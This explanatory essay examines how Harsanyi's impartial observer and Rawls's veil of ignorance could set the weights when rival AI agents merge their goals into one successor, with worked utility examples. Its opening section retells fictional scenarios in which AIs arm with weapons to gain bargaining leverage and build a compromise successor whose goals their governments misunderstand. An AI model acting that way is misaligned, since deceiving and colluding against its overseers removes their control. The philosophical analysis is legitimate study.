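# Harsanyi's impartial observer and Rawls's veil of ignorance as ways to set the weights when rival agents merge their objectives

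## What it means to merge two agents' goals, and what the weights decide

Harsanyi's impartial observer and Rawls's veil of ignorance are thought experiments about fair choice. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each asked what arrangements a person would choose for a human society without knowing which member of it they would be. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the same ideas to how two powerful agents with conflicting goals should share control of a single successor that serves them both.

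In a merger, two or more agents agree to hand their resources to one successor, which then pursues a combination of their goals. The merger weights are the numbers that set how much each party's goals count in that combination. When the goals conflict, the party with the larger weight gets its way more often.

### Merging instead of fighting

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the standard illustration. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another, from a distant galaxy, wants to turn it into thumbtacks. They could fight when they meet, but a war would use up resources that both want, might leave the winner too weak to face a third rival, and might drive the loser to destroy everything. Suppose both can predict how the war would go and agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning. They can then skip the war and design a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks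 in a 60/40 mix.

A treaty that split the universe 60/40 would also avoid the war, but a merger has the advantage that a single owner can put each resource to its best use. Metal that suits paperclips goes into paperclips wherever it is, and the two sides don't need to trade across a border.

The parties can be nations or individual people as well as superintelligences. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations that must decide whether to deploy one very powerful AI system together, and a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands.

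Besides designing the successor, each side must be sure that the other has given up its resources. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from April 2025, describes one solution, in which both sides replace their old systems with the successor step by step, under mutual inspection. A side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the successor, as well as all of its rival's. The scheme works only if designers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend. In the story, an American and a Chinese AI do build such a successor. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, though their governments believe that it will serve both countries.

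### Weights from strength, and weights from behind a veil

Weights that follow each side's chance of victory are easy to argue for, because a strong party has little reason to accept much less than it could take by force. But they also reward the power to do harm. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another fictional scenario, two AIs called Agent-4 and Deep-2 negotiate with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out conflict, but they have prepared biological and conventional weapons. Elara-3 dreads the destruction and would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 ends up with 50% of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each. The story isn't evidence of what real systems would do, but its bargaining logic is ordinary. A party that can cause more damage, or minds damage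 less, can ask for more, so an agent that expects this has a reason to arm before it negotiates.

Strength may also be a matter of luck, such as which project started a few months earlier. An agent that considers this might favour a rule that would have protected it if the luck had gone the other way. In the same post, Alexander suggests that superintelligences might give more weight to the weaker side's values, so as to do better in cases where they are the weaker side. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of commentary on the post, objects that it is unclear which starting situation the parties should imagine themselves back into. Some agents, perhaps because their values are very complicated, may never have had any chance of being the strong one.

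Real ignorance can have an effect similar to the imagined ignorance in Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made before anyone knows who will come out ahead tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

The veil of ignorance turns this thought into a procedure. The parties choose the weights without knowing which party they are, so nobody can tilt the weights to their own advantage. Their choice depends on how they handle this uncertainty. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each party and picks the weights with the best average result. Rawls's parties don't use such probabilities and instead pick the weights that leave the worst-off party as well off as possible.

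In 1953 Harsanyi introduced the impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, the economist William Vickrey had suggested such a choice in 1945 without developing it in detail, and Harsanyi came to it independently. Harsanyi's separate 1955 theorem shows that under certain conditions a group's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it leaves the weights open. Equal weights come only from the observer argument together with a common scale of utility. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) rejected Harsanyi's conclusion and used the veil to argue for equal liberties, fair opportunity and, after these, the best prospects for the worst-off. The application to artificial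 agents is recent. In 2017 Critch started from Harsanyi's weighted sum and asked how a machine with two owners should set its priorities. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a language model, which has no class, gender or nationality of its own, could come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than a human can.

### Utility functions

Two agents' goals must be expressed as numbers before they can be weighted. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent has such a function if its choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Such an agent is called an expected-utility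 agent.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a cake as their example. Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. A coin toss between the whole cake and nothing has an expected utility of 15, so Alice prefers half a cake for certain. She would prefer the gamble only if her chance of winning were above two-thirds, because two-thirds of 30 is 20.

The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary. Multiplying all three by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 205 and 305. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 155, which is still less than 205, and the break-even chance is still two-thirds. As Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, replacing any utility function V with a + bV, where b is positive, leaves every preference unchanged.

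Changing the scale does not affect comparisons between Alice's own gains. On either set of numbers, half a cake takes her two-thirds of the way from nothing to the whole cake. But the numbers cannot show whether half a cake matters as much to Bob as to Alice. Even if his numbers are also 0, 20 and 30, we could describe his choices equally well with 0, 200 and 300. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore note that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, even for those who accept its premises, supports comparing gains and losses within one person but not between people.

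A weight in a merger has no meaning by itself, because doubling Bob's utility numbers has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling his weight.

### The Pareto frontier and the disagreement point

Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide the cake for them. If Bob's utility has the same form as Alice's, the three possible divisions give them utilities of (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's first. All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. The robot could also toss a coin and give the winner the whole cake, which is worth 15 to each of them in expectation. Both would do better with half each, so the coin toss is not on the frontier.

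Parties to a merger have good reason to want a successor that stays on the frontier, because anywhere else one of them could do better without the other doing worse. But they would still disagree about which point on the frontier to choose, since Alice would most like (30, 0) and Bob (0, 30).

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't agree to merge. Critch points out that parties who cannot agree will fall back on non-cooperation, perhaps with separate machines that compete. The result could be conflict between domestic robots in a home or an arms race between states. Neither party will accept a merger that gives it less than this fallback. If Alice already owned half of the cake, she would refuse any plan that gives her an expected utility below 20, which would rule out (0, 30).

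### Two agents and 100 units

We can compare rules for setting the weights using a small example with two expected-utility agents, P and Q. If they merge, their successor controls 100 units of resources and devotes a fraction s of them to P's goals and the rest, 1 − s, to Q's. P's utility is then s, and Q's is √(1 − s). If they don't merge, each gets a utility of 0.

P values every unit equally, so 50 units for certain are as good for P as a coin toss for all 100. Q values the first units more than later ones. With 25 units Q's utility is √0.25 = 0.5, so 25 units for certain are as good for Q as the same coin toss. We assume that P and Q agree about all probabilities, because Critch and Russell prove that a successor with fixed weights can fail to reach the frontier when the parties' beliefs differ.

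Every division that uses all 100 units is on the frontier, because a unit more for P is a unit less for Q. Now give P's utility a weight of w and Q's a weight of 1 − w. The successor chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

w × s + (1 − w) × √(1 − s)

Moving a little more to P raises the first term at the rate w and lowers the second at the rate (1 − w) / (2√(1 − s)). The successor keeps moving resources to P until the two rates are equal, which happens at

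s = 1 − ((1 − w) / 2w)²

If w is one-third or less, Q's loss is at least as great as P's gain from the very start, and Q gets everything. Above one-third, each weight picks out a different division:

| Weight on P | Weight on Q | Units for P | P's utility | Q's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 88.9 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 98.4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

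Critch and Russell prove a general result behind this pattern. If the successor can also choose at random between policies, every point on the frontier maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Arguing about weights is therefore a way of arguing about which point on the frontier to choose.

The weights are not shares of the resources. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, P gets almost 89 of the 100 units. The division also depends on the arbitrary unit used to measure Q's utility. Doubling Q's utility to 2√(1 − s) leaves Q's preferences unchanged, but the same weights then give P only 55.6 units.

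In the 60/40 bargain between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, suppose the alternative to merging is a war that P has a 60% chance of winning, and that the winner takes all 100 units undamaged. On the original scales, P's expected utility from the war is 0.6, as good as 60 units for certain. Q's is 0.4, as good as 16 units for certain. Both therefore prefer any merger that gives P between 60 and 84 units, so they can gain from merging even when fighting destroys nothing. But weights of 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q would leave Q with about 11 units, and Q would rather fight. Both would accept a weight for P between about 0.44 and 0.56, so P could be the likelier winner and still agree to a weight below one-half.

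In the running example, both parties have a fallback of 0. No division gives either of them less than that, so they can choose any point on the frontier.

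## Why a merged goal is a weighted sum, and why the weights stay open

The successor of P and Q maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, though it could instead have maximized their product or the smaller of the two. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason to choose a sum. Harsanyi wrote about a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same if we replace the society with the successor and its members with P and Q.

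The theorem has three premises:

1. Each party is an expected-utility agent.
2. The successor is an expected-utility agent.
3. Whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, the successor is indifferent too. Economists call this condition Pareto Indifference.

It follows that the successor's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that has no effect on its choices:

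U = a × (P's utility) + b × (Q's utility) + constant

Pivato states the result in this form in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, which condenses a longer treatment by the economist John Weymark. The third premise means that the successor has no goals of its own, so if neither P nor Q cares what color the factories are, the successor doesn't either.

### The proof for two parties

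The example with 100 units shows why the sum appears. Suppose the successor can also destroy units, and set the utility of destroying everything to 0 for P, Q and the successor. Let a be the successor's utility when P gets all 100 units, and b its utility when Q gets them all. We want to find the successor's utility when P gets 75 units and Q gets 25, a division worth 0.75 to P and 0.5 to Q.

First, suppose P gets its 75 units and the successor destroys the other 25. P would be just as happy with a 75% chance of all 100 units and a 25% chance of nothing. Q gets nothing either way. Both parties are indifferent between the sure outcome and the gamble, so the successor must be too. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.75a for the successor, so giving P 75 units and Q nothing must also have a utility of 0.75a.

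The same reasoning works for Q. If Q gets 25 units and the successor destroys the rest, Q is as well off as with a coin toss for all 100 units, and P gets nothing in either case. The successor's utility is therefore 0.5b.

Suppose one coin toss gives P 75 units and Q 25 on heads, and gives neither anything on tails. A second toss gives only P its 75 units on heads, and only Q its 25 on tails. Both tosses give P a one-half chance of 75 units and Q a one-half chance of 25. Neither party prefers one toss to the other, so the successor can't either. Half the utility of the 75/25 division must then equal half of 0.75a plus half of 0.5b, so the division is worth 0.75a + 0.5b. Any other division gives a weighted sum in the same way.

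In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof of this kind about dividing fruit between two people. They point out that it assumes any result for one party can be combined with any result for the other, an assumption Harsanyi did not state until 1992. This is why the successor in our example had to be able to destroy units. The theorem holds without the assumption, but the proof then needs linear algebra and the weights may not be unique.

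Comparing the two coin tosses is the step that rules out other formulas. A successor that multiplied the parties' utilities would value the first toss at 0.19 and the second at 0, although P and Q are indifferent between them. Anyone who thinks it better for both parties to get something will be inclined to reject this step, which is the basis for the objection that a weighted sum cannot favor compromise.

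### What the stronger conditions add

Pareto Indifference alone says very little about the weights. Pivato lists what each further condition adds:

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Indifference | If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the successor | Weights exist, but any of them may be zero or negative |
| Semistrong Pareto | If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor | No weight is negative |
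| Strong Pareto | Also, if at least one of those parties strictly prefers the first gamble, so does the successor | Every weight is positive |
| Independent Prospects | For each party, there are two gambles between which that party alone has a preference | The weights are unique, up to a common factor |

A successor with a negative weight on P would rather destroy a unit than give it to P. This still satisfies Pareto Indifference, which applies only when P is indifferent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, keeps this weaker condition so that the combined preference can oppose a sociopath's when everyone else is indifferent.

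Semistrong Pareto excludes such spite but allows a weight of zero on Q, because a successor that ignores Q never goes against something both parties want. Critch points out that serving one party without regard for the other is Pareto optimal, though two nations would hardly agree to it. Strong Pareto does exclude a zero weight. Suppose P gets 50 units and the successor can either give the other 50 to Q or destroy them. P is indifferent, and so is a successor with no weight on Q, but Strong Pareto requires the successor to prefer giving them to Q.

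An agent with a positive weight may still get almost nothing. With weights of 0.999 for P and 0.001 for Q, Q would get about 0.000025 of the 100 units.

Independent Prospects holds for P and Q even if the successor can't destroy anything. Q is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100, but P prefers the certain division, which leaves it 75 units. P is indifferent between an even split and the coin toss, but Q prefers the split. The condition would fail if Q valued every unit equally, as P does, and the successor had to use them all, because any gain for P would then be an equal loss for Q. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then describe the same successor as weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because with either pair the successor would prefer whatever P prefers.

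Real successors may not meet any of these conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025, revised June 2026) shows that small violations keep the successor's utility close to a weighted sum. Suppose the successor sometimes prefers an option that no party finds better than the alternative, but never by more than ε on its own utility scale. Its utility for every option then lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum with no negative weights. If the successor's scale runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the weighted sum is off by at most 0.01. The result supports using a weighted sum but doesn't help choose the weights.

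### Nothing in the theorem makes the weights equal

The four conditions still allow any pair of positive weights, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. To get equal weights, d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add a condition called Anonymity, under which swapping the parties' utility levels makes no difference. In our example, 0.8 for P and 0.3 for Q would be as good as 0.3 for P and 0.8 for Q. Then 0.8a + 0.3b must equal 0.3a + 0.8b, which is possible only if a and b are equal.

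Anonymity is a fairness premise that does not follow from expected-utility theory or any of the Pareto conditions. It also requires a common scale of utility, as does Harsanyi's argument, which assumes an equal chance of being each person.

The theorem can seem to give equal weights when people write its formula without them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that we can build the weights into the utility scales and then simply add the utilities. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, we could measure P's utility as 0.6s and Q's as 0.4√(1 − s). The successor would then maximize a plain sum, but P would still get 88.9 of the 100 units.

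### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far P and Q have agreed on the probabilities in every gamble. If they disagree, fixed weights can leave both worse off by their own estimates.

Critch and Russell show this with an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from half a cake. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because once it sees the cake, the color doesn't change what a slice is worth to either of them. With equal weights it always cuts the cake in half, and with very unequal weights it always gives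 the whole cake to the same person, so no fixed weights let both Alice and Bob expect 27.

Critch's 2017 paper derived the rule that a Pareto-optimal successor must follow instead. Before it acts, the successor maximizes a weighted sum of P's and Q's expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is an average over the possible observations, so an observation counts more in P's expectation if P thinks it is likely. After an observation, the successor must therefore multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to that observation.

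Suppose that P and Q start with equal weights, and the successor observes something to which P gave a probability of 0.8 and Q gave 0.4. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for P and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for Q. Dividing both by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 2/3 for P and 1/3 for Q. A second observation with the same probabilities would make them 4/5 and 1/5. After ten such observations, P's weight would be about 1,000 times Q's.

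P and Q can both have reason to want this rule. With fixed equal weights, P gets 75 units, worth 0.75 to P, and Q gets 25, worth 0.5 to Q. Under the rule, P gets 93.75 units if the successor makes the observation. If it doesn't, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4, and Q gets all 100 units. P's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75, the same as with fixed weights. Q's is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, up from 0.5.

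The successor thus settles a bet between the parties by giving more weight to both the beliefs and the goals of the party that predicts better. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move has a 20% chance of slipping. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successes in a row it turned toward goal 1. Each success had raised the first party's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, or about sixfold over the eight moves. In a run where moves could slip, the first move failed. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to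 zero at once and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate how the losing party would see its prospects. That party, which wanted goal 2, expected to do well until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A merger would therefore have to bind the parties before the first observation arrives.

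### Whether the parties should bet at all

There is a case against letting the parties bet. The cake plan gives one person 30 and the other 0, for a total of 30 whatever the color, while cutting the cake in half gives a total of 40. Anyone who counted Alice and Bob equally on these scales would prefer to cut the cake, whatever they believed about its color. The parties agree on the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss an argument by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that counting this kind of agreement confuses views about facts with views about values. Pitis also notes that the bet is a poor outcome for the group if the successor knows more than the parties do, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together first.

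Critch's result assumes that P and Q already know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Each then has reason, by its own beliefs, to insist on the bet. But if Q has seen evidence that P hasn't, P should want to learn from it before agreeing to anything. Two capable agents could compare evidence before merging, and if their beliefs became similar, the weights would hardly change afterwards. Critch also warns that the parties may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

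If the parties assign different probabilities, an ordinary expected-utility successor with a single set of beliefs cannot satisfy both Strong Pareto and Independent Prospects. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe this result, known as the probability agreement theorem. Critch's successor avoids it because it judges P's prospects by P's beliefs and Q's by Q's.

Recent work extends the problem to parties with imprecise beliefs, who each consider a range of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the parties' utilities still combine as a weighted sum, but that the planner has to exclude someone's preferences if no set of probabilities is among the most plausible for every party. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the condition that the group may rank one option at least as high as another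 only if some member does. With this added condition, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all members share one exact set of probabilities. If they share a range instead, one member must dictate both the group's goals and its beliefs.

### When one party is more patient

Fixed weights can also fail when the parties agree about all the facts but differ in patience. A discount factor measures how much an agent values a benefit one step later, compared with the same benefit now. Pitis gives the example of a person with two goals, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the possible plans have these values:

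| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same result every day, so the person plays forever, which was the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves more generally that if the parties' discount factors can differ, no combined preference with fixed weights can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and Pareto Indifference and also stay consistent over time. Multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor at every step solves this. After one day of play, the weights in the example become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

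In a merger, the more patient party therefore gains weight over time. Suppose P and Q start with equal weights, and their annual discount factors are 0.99 and 0.9. P's share of the total weight rises to 72% after ten years and to more than 99% after fifty. Q can accept this at the start because it cares so little about what happens fifty years later. But if Q still exists by then, it may regret the agreement.

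To address this problem, Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights keep moving part of the way back toward their starting values. If they moved back by 5% each year, Q's share would settle at about 27% instead of vanishing. The successor would then depart somewhat from its original plan, and the parties would have to decide how much departure to allow as well as which weights to start from.

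## How an equal chance of being each party leads to equal weights

Under Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the merged objective of P and Q is a weighted sum, but the weights can be any positive pair. His impartial observer theorem narrows the choice with a thought experiment in which a chooser ranks the possible divisions of the 100 units while having an equal chance of being P or Q. If the chooser has a common scale for comparing the two positions, P and Q get equal weights.

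Harsanyi developed the argument over more than twenty years. The 1953 version takes up only two pages and uses no symbols, as *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) notes. In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi added that the observer must judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it. He gave a more formal statement in 1977, but it still left unstated an assumption that Mongin's reconstruction makes explicit.

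### Gambles over who one is

Each situation the observer compares specifies what happens and which party the observer is. For example, being P when P gets 75 units is a different situation from being Q when P gets 75 units. Economists call these situations extended alternatives, and a gamble over them an extended lottery. One extended lottery gives a 30% chance of being P when the successor splits the units evenly and a 70% chance of being Q when P gets everything.

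Being Q means having Q's goals as well as Q's share of the resources. Mongin shows how much this requires of the observer with an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a devout Muslim eats pork and a devout Hindu eats beef. The observer must set aside their own tastes in food and decide whether it is worse to break Muslim law as a devout Muslim or Hindu law as a devout Hindu.

### From extended lotteries to an average

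Harsanyi assumes that the observer is an expected-utility agent, so a utility function can represent its preferences among extended lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the form of this function for two people dividing fruit, and the same steps work for P and Q.

Suppose first that the observer is certain to be P. Under the Principle of Acceptance, it then ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, exactly as P does. P is indifferent between 75 units for certain and a 75% chance of all 100. The observer must therefore be indifferent between being P with 75 units and a gamble with a 75% chance of being P with everything and a 25% chance of being P with nothing. On the observer's scale, being P with 75 units lies three-quarters of the way from being P with nothing to being P with everything. The same reasoning works for any other share, so the observer's utility for being P is P's own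 utility, stretched and shifted:

Observer's utility for being P = a × (P's utility) + c

Here c is the observer's utility for being P with nothing, and a is the distance from there to being P with all 100 units. The same reasoning for Q gives:

Observer's utility for being Q = b × (Q's utility) + d

Now give the observer an equal chance of being either party. Each division of the units becomes an extended lottery with two equally likely results, and its expected utility is:

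½ × [a × (P's utility) + c] + ½ × [b × (Q's utility) + d]

The numbers c and d are the same for every division, so they don't affect the choice. If a and b are equal, the observer ranks divisions by the plain average of the two utilities. For n parties with utilities u₁ to uₙ on a common scale, the formula is:

W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Each party has a weight of 1/n. Harsanyi's last premise is that an impartial judge would rank outcomes as this observer does, so an impartially designed successor would maximize W.

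### The division the observer chooses

In the running example, P's utility is s and Q's is √(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the units that goes to P. Both utilities run from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Suppose that the observer accepts these scales as they stand, so that a and b are both 1. It then maximizes:

½ × s + ½ × √(1 − s)

This is the successor's weighted sum with a weight w of ½ on P, so the earlier formula for the division, s = 1 − ((1 − w) / 2w)², gives s = 1 − (½)² = ¾. P gets 75 units and Q gets 25, with utilities of 0.75 and 0.5. Other divisions have a lower average:

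| Units for P | P's utility | Q's utility | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.604 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, P and Q get unequal shares and unequal utilities. Q's first 25 units take it halfway to its maximum utility, and after that an extra unit adds more utility if it goes to P. The observer accepts the risk of being Q with a quarter of the resources because it gains more if it turns out to be P. Rawls thought a chooser in this position should be more cautious.

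The observer ignores bargaining strength. If the alternative to merging were the war that P has a 60% chance of winning, both parties would still accept 75 units for P. But if P's chance of winning were 80%, P would expect a utility of 0.8 from fighting and would refuse.

### Why the observer takes on each party's goals

Vickrey's earlier version of the argument shows what the Principle of Acceptance adds. Vickrey's chooser doesn't know which income it will have but keeps its own tastes. Suppose P chooses this way, with an equal chance of getting either share of the 100 units. P values every unit equally and expects 50 units under any division, so it has no preference among the divisions. Q values the first units most, so in the same position it would choose an even split.

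P and Q would therefore disagree even behind the veil. Mongin points out that Vickrey's argument gives a single answer only if everyone has the same preferences among gambles. He also doubts that people who judge every position by their own tastes are impartial enough to make a moral judgment. Under the Principle of Acceptance, both P and Q would use P's preferences to judge being P and Q's preferences to judge being Q.

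A drawback of the principle is that an observer following it must take every party's goals as they are, and can't give a goal less weight for being cruel or pointless.

### Why the chances must be equal

If the observer had a 60% chance of being P, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and P would get 88.9 units. Justifying equal weights therefore requires a reason to assume equal chances. Harsanyi's reason was that an impartial person judges as if they didn't know their own position, and that complete ignorance means having the same chance of being in each position.

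Mongin objects to the second step because it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence about them. Many probability theorists reject this principle. Mongin proves that if observers use their own subjective probabilities instead, they still arrive at a weighted sum, but the weights follow those probabilities and are usually unequal. *The ignorant observer* represents ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Under the paper's strictest conditions, the observer's ranking mixes Harsanyi's average with Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

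In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) also argues that no known facts about a society support assuming an equal chance of being anyone in it. He considers a possible basis for that assumption, adapted from the economist Francis Edgeworth. If a society makes many small decisions and people move at random between positions, gains and losses will even out over a lifetime. Rawls replies that major decisions have large and lasting effects, as when a country removes its food tariffs and permanently weakens its landowners. Edgeworth's assumptions fit a merger even less well, since P and Q merge only once and can't trade places afterwards.

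A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the equal chance is a way of treating the parties equally, not an estimate of anything. It would then play the same role as the Anonymity condition that we can add to the aggregation theorem. Mongin doesn't object to equal treatment as an ethical idea but points out that the argument then assumes equal weights as a premise. This seems right. The thought experiment doesn't derive equal treatment from ignorance alone, though it may still help people see why they should accept the premise.

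P could also complain that it never faced such a gamble, since it always knew that it was P. Rawls discusses this kind of complaint through a slaveholder who defends slavery by the standard of greatest average happiness and claims that he would have chosen that standard even at the risk of being a slave himself. In Rawls's view, the slaves have to show that people behind the veil would reject the standard. They can't just reply that nobody ever ran that risk, because an argument from a hypothetical contract doesn't depend on any real agreement.

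The parties must also agree on who is on the list before anyone can assign the chances. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, assumes a fixed population and sets aside the ethical questions raised by a population whose membership can change. If P could copy itself before the list closed and both copies counted, P's goals would have a weight of two-thirds and would get about 94 units.

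### Comparing being P with being Q

Equal chances still don't produce equal weights if a and b differ. Suppose the observer thinks the difference between having nothing and having everything matters twice as much when one is P as when one is Q. Then a is 1 and b is ½, so the weights are two to one, and P again gets about 94 units.

Only the size of this difference affects the weights. The observer might rate being P at 5 with nothing and 6 with everything, and being Q at 0 with nothing and 1 with everything. It would much rather be P with nothing than Q with everything, yet it would give P and Q equal weights because the difference is 1 for both.

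P's and Q's own choices can't reveal these distances. The Principle of Acceptance applies only when the observer compares two situations in which it is the same party. The observer needs further preferences, such as one between being P with 50 units and being Q with 20. The choice of utility units for P and Q depends on these preferences, so the argument for equal weights does too.

### Whose preferences does the observer have?

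In section 27 of his book, Rawls grants much of Harsanyi's argument. He agrees that, setting aside the problem of comparing utility between people, a chooser who has no aversion to risk and treats all positions as equally likely has the best prospects in the society with the highest average utility. At the end of section 28, he raises a deeper difficulty. In an ordinary gamble, the chooser values every prize by the chooser's own aims, but Harsanyi's observer values being P by P's aims and being Q by Q's, and then averages the results. Rawls doubts that this average is a meaningful expectation, because it mixes several systems of aims and expresses nobody's.

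The example illustrates his concern. The 75/25 division is worth 0.75 by P's goals and 0.5 by Q's, but the observer values it at the average, 0.625, which neither party's goals would give.

One reply is that the observer converts both utilities to its own scale before averaging them. If it can rank every extended lottery consistently, it has a single set of preferences, and 0.625 is an ordinary expected utility.

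Mongin gives a related reply to the economist Jerome Rothenberg, who objected that an observer who fully identifies with someone else is no longer the one doing the preferring. On Harsanyi's account, the observer uses the laws of psychology to work out what it would want under the influences that shaped P and under those that shaped Q, without having to enter anyone's mind. It then decides which of the two situations it prefers, so the preference is still its own.

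These replies show that the observer's preferences can be coherent, but not where they come from. If the observer prefers being P with 50 units to being Q with 20 because of its own aims, an observer with different aims might prefer the opposite. If it has no aims, it's hard to see why it would prefer either. Rawls also mentions a chooser who is a perfect altruist and reasons as if certain to occupy every position. This removes the gamble, but the altruist must still compare P's gains with Q's.

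### Why different observers may choose different weights

Harsanyi thought that all observers would make the same comparisons and share the same preferences among extended alternatives. He reasoned that people's preferences have causes, such as upbringing and temperament. If we knew all the causes and the laws of psychology, we could write down one function, the same for everyone, that gives the utility anyone would get from any situation under any set of causes.

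Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. A cause of someone's preferences isn't thereby something that the person prefers. Broome's example is a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement with age. At age t, the person's utility is:

(t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement)

The formula describes only preferences between comfort and excitement, so we can't use it to tell which age the person prefers. With 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and logarithms to base 10, it gives 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50, which makes being 50 look better. If we multiply the utilities at each age by 100/t, what the person wants at that age doesn't change, but the numbers become 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50, so being 20 now looks better.

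Harsanyi's universal function has the same problem. It gives each party's ranking when we enter the causes of that party's preferences, but it doesn't rank being P against being Q.

Broome, an academic at the time, preferred an academic's life to a financial adviser's, even when each life came with the tastes that suited it. He expected a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. His own preference rested on how much he valued knowledge when he made the comparison, though he knew he would value it less as a financial adviser.

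Mongin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Observers could all make the same predictions about how well an outcome would satisfy P or Q and still have different preferences about which party to be. Without also assuming that all observers share the same extended preferences, Mongin can prove only that each observer maximizes its own average of the parties' utilities, with those utilities scaled in its own way.

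This could leave P and Q almost as far apart as they were without the veil. Suppose that each agent, when it takes the observer's place, thinks that the difference between getting nothing and getting everything matters twice as much for itself as for the other. P's calculation then gives P about 94 units, and Q's gives Q all 100, even though both have used equal chances and followed the Principle of Acceptance.

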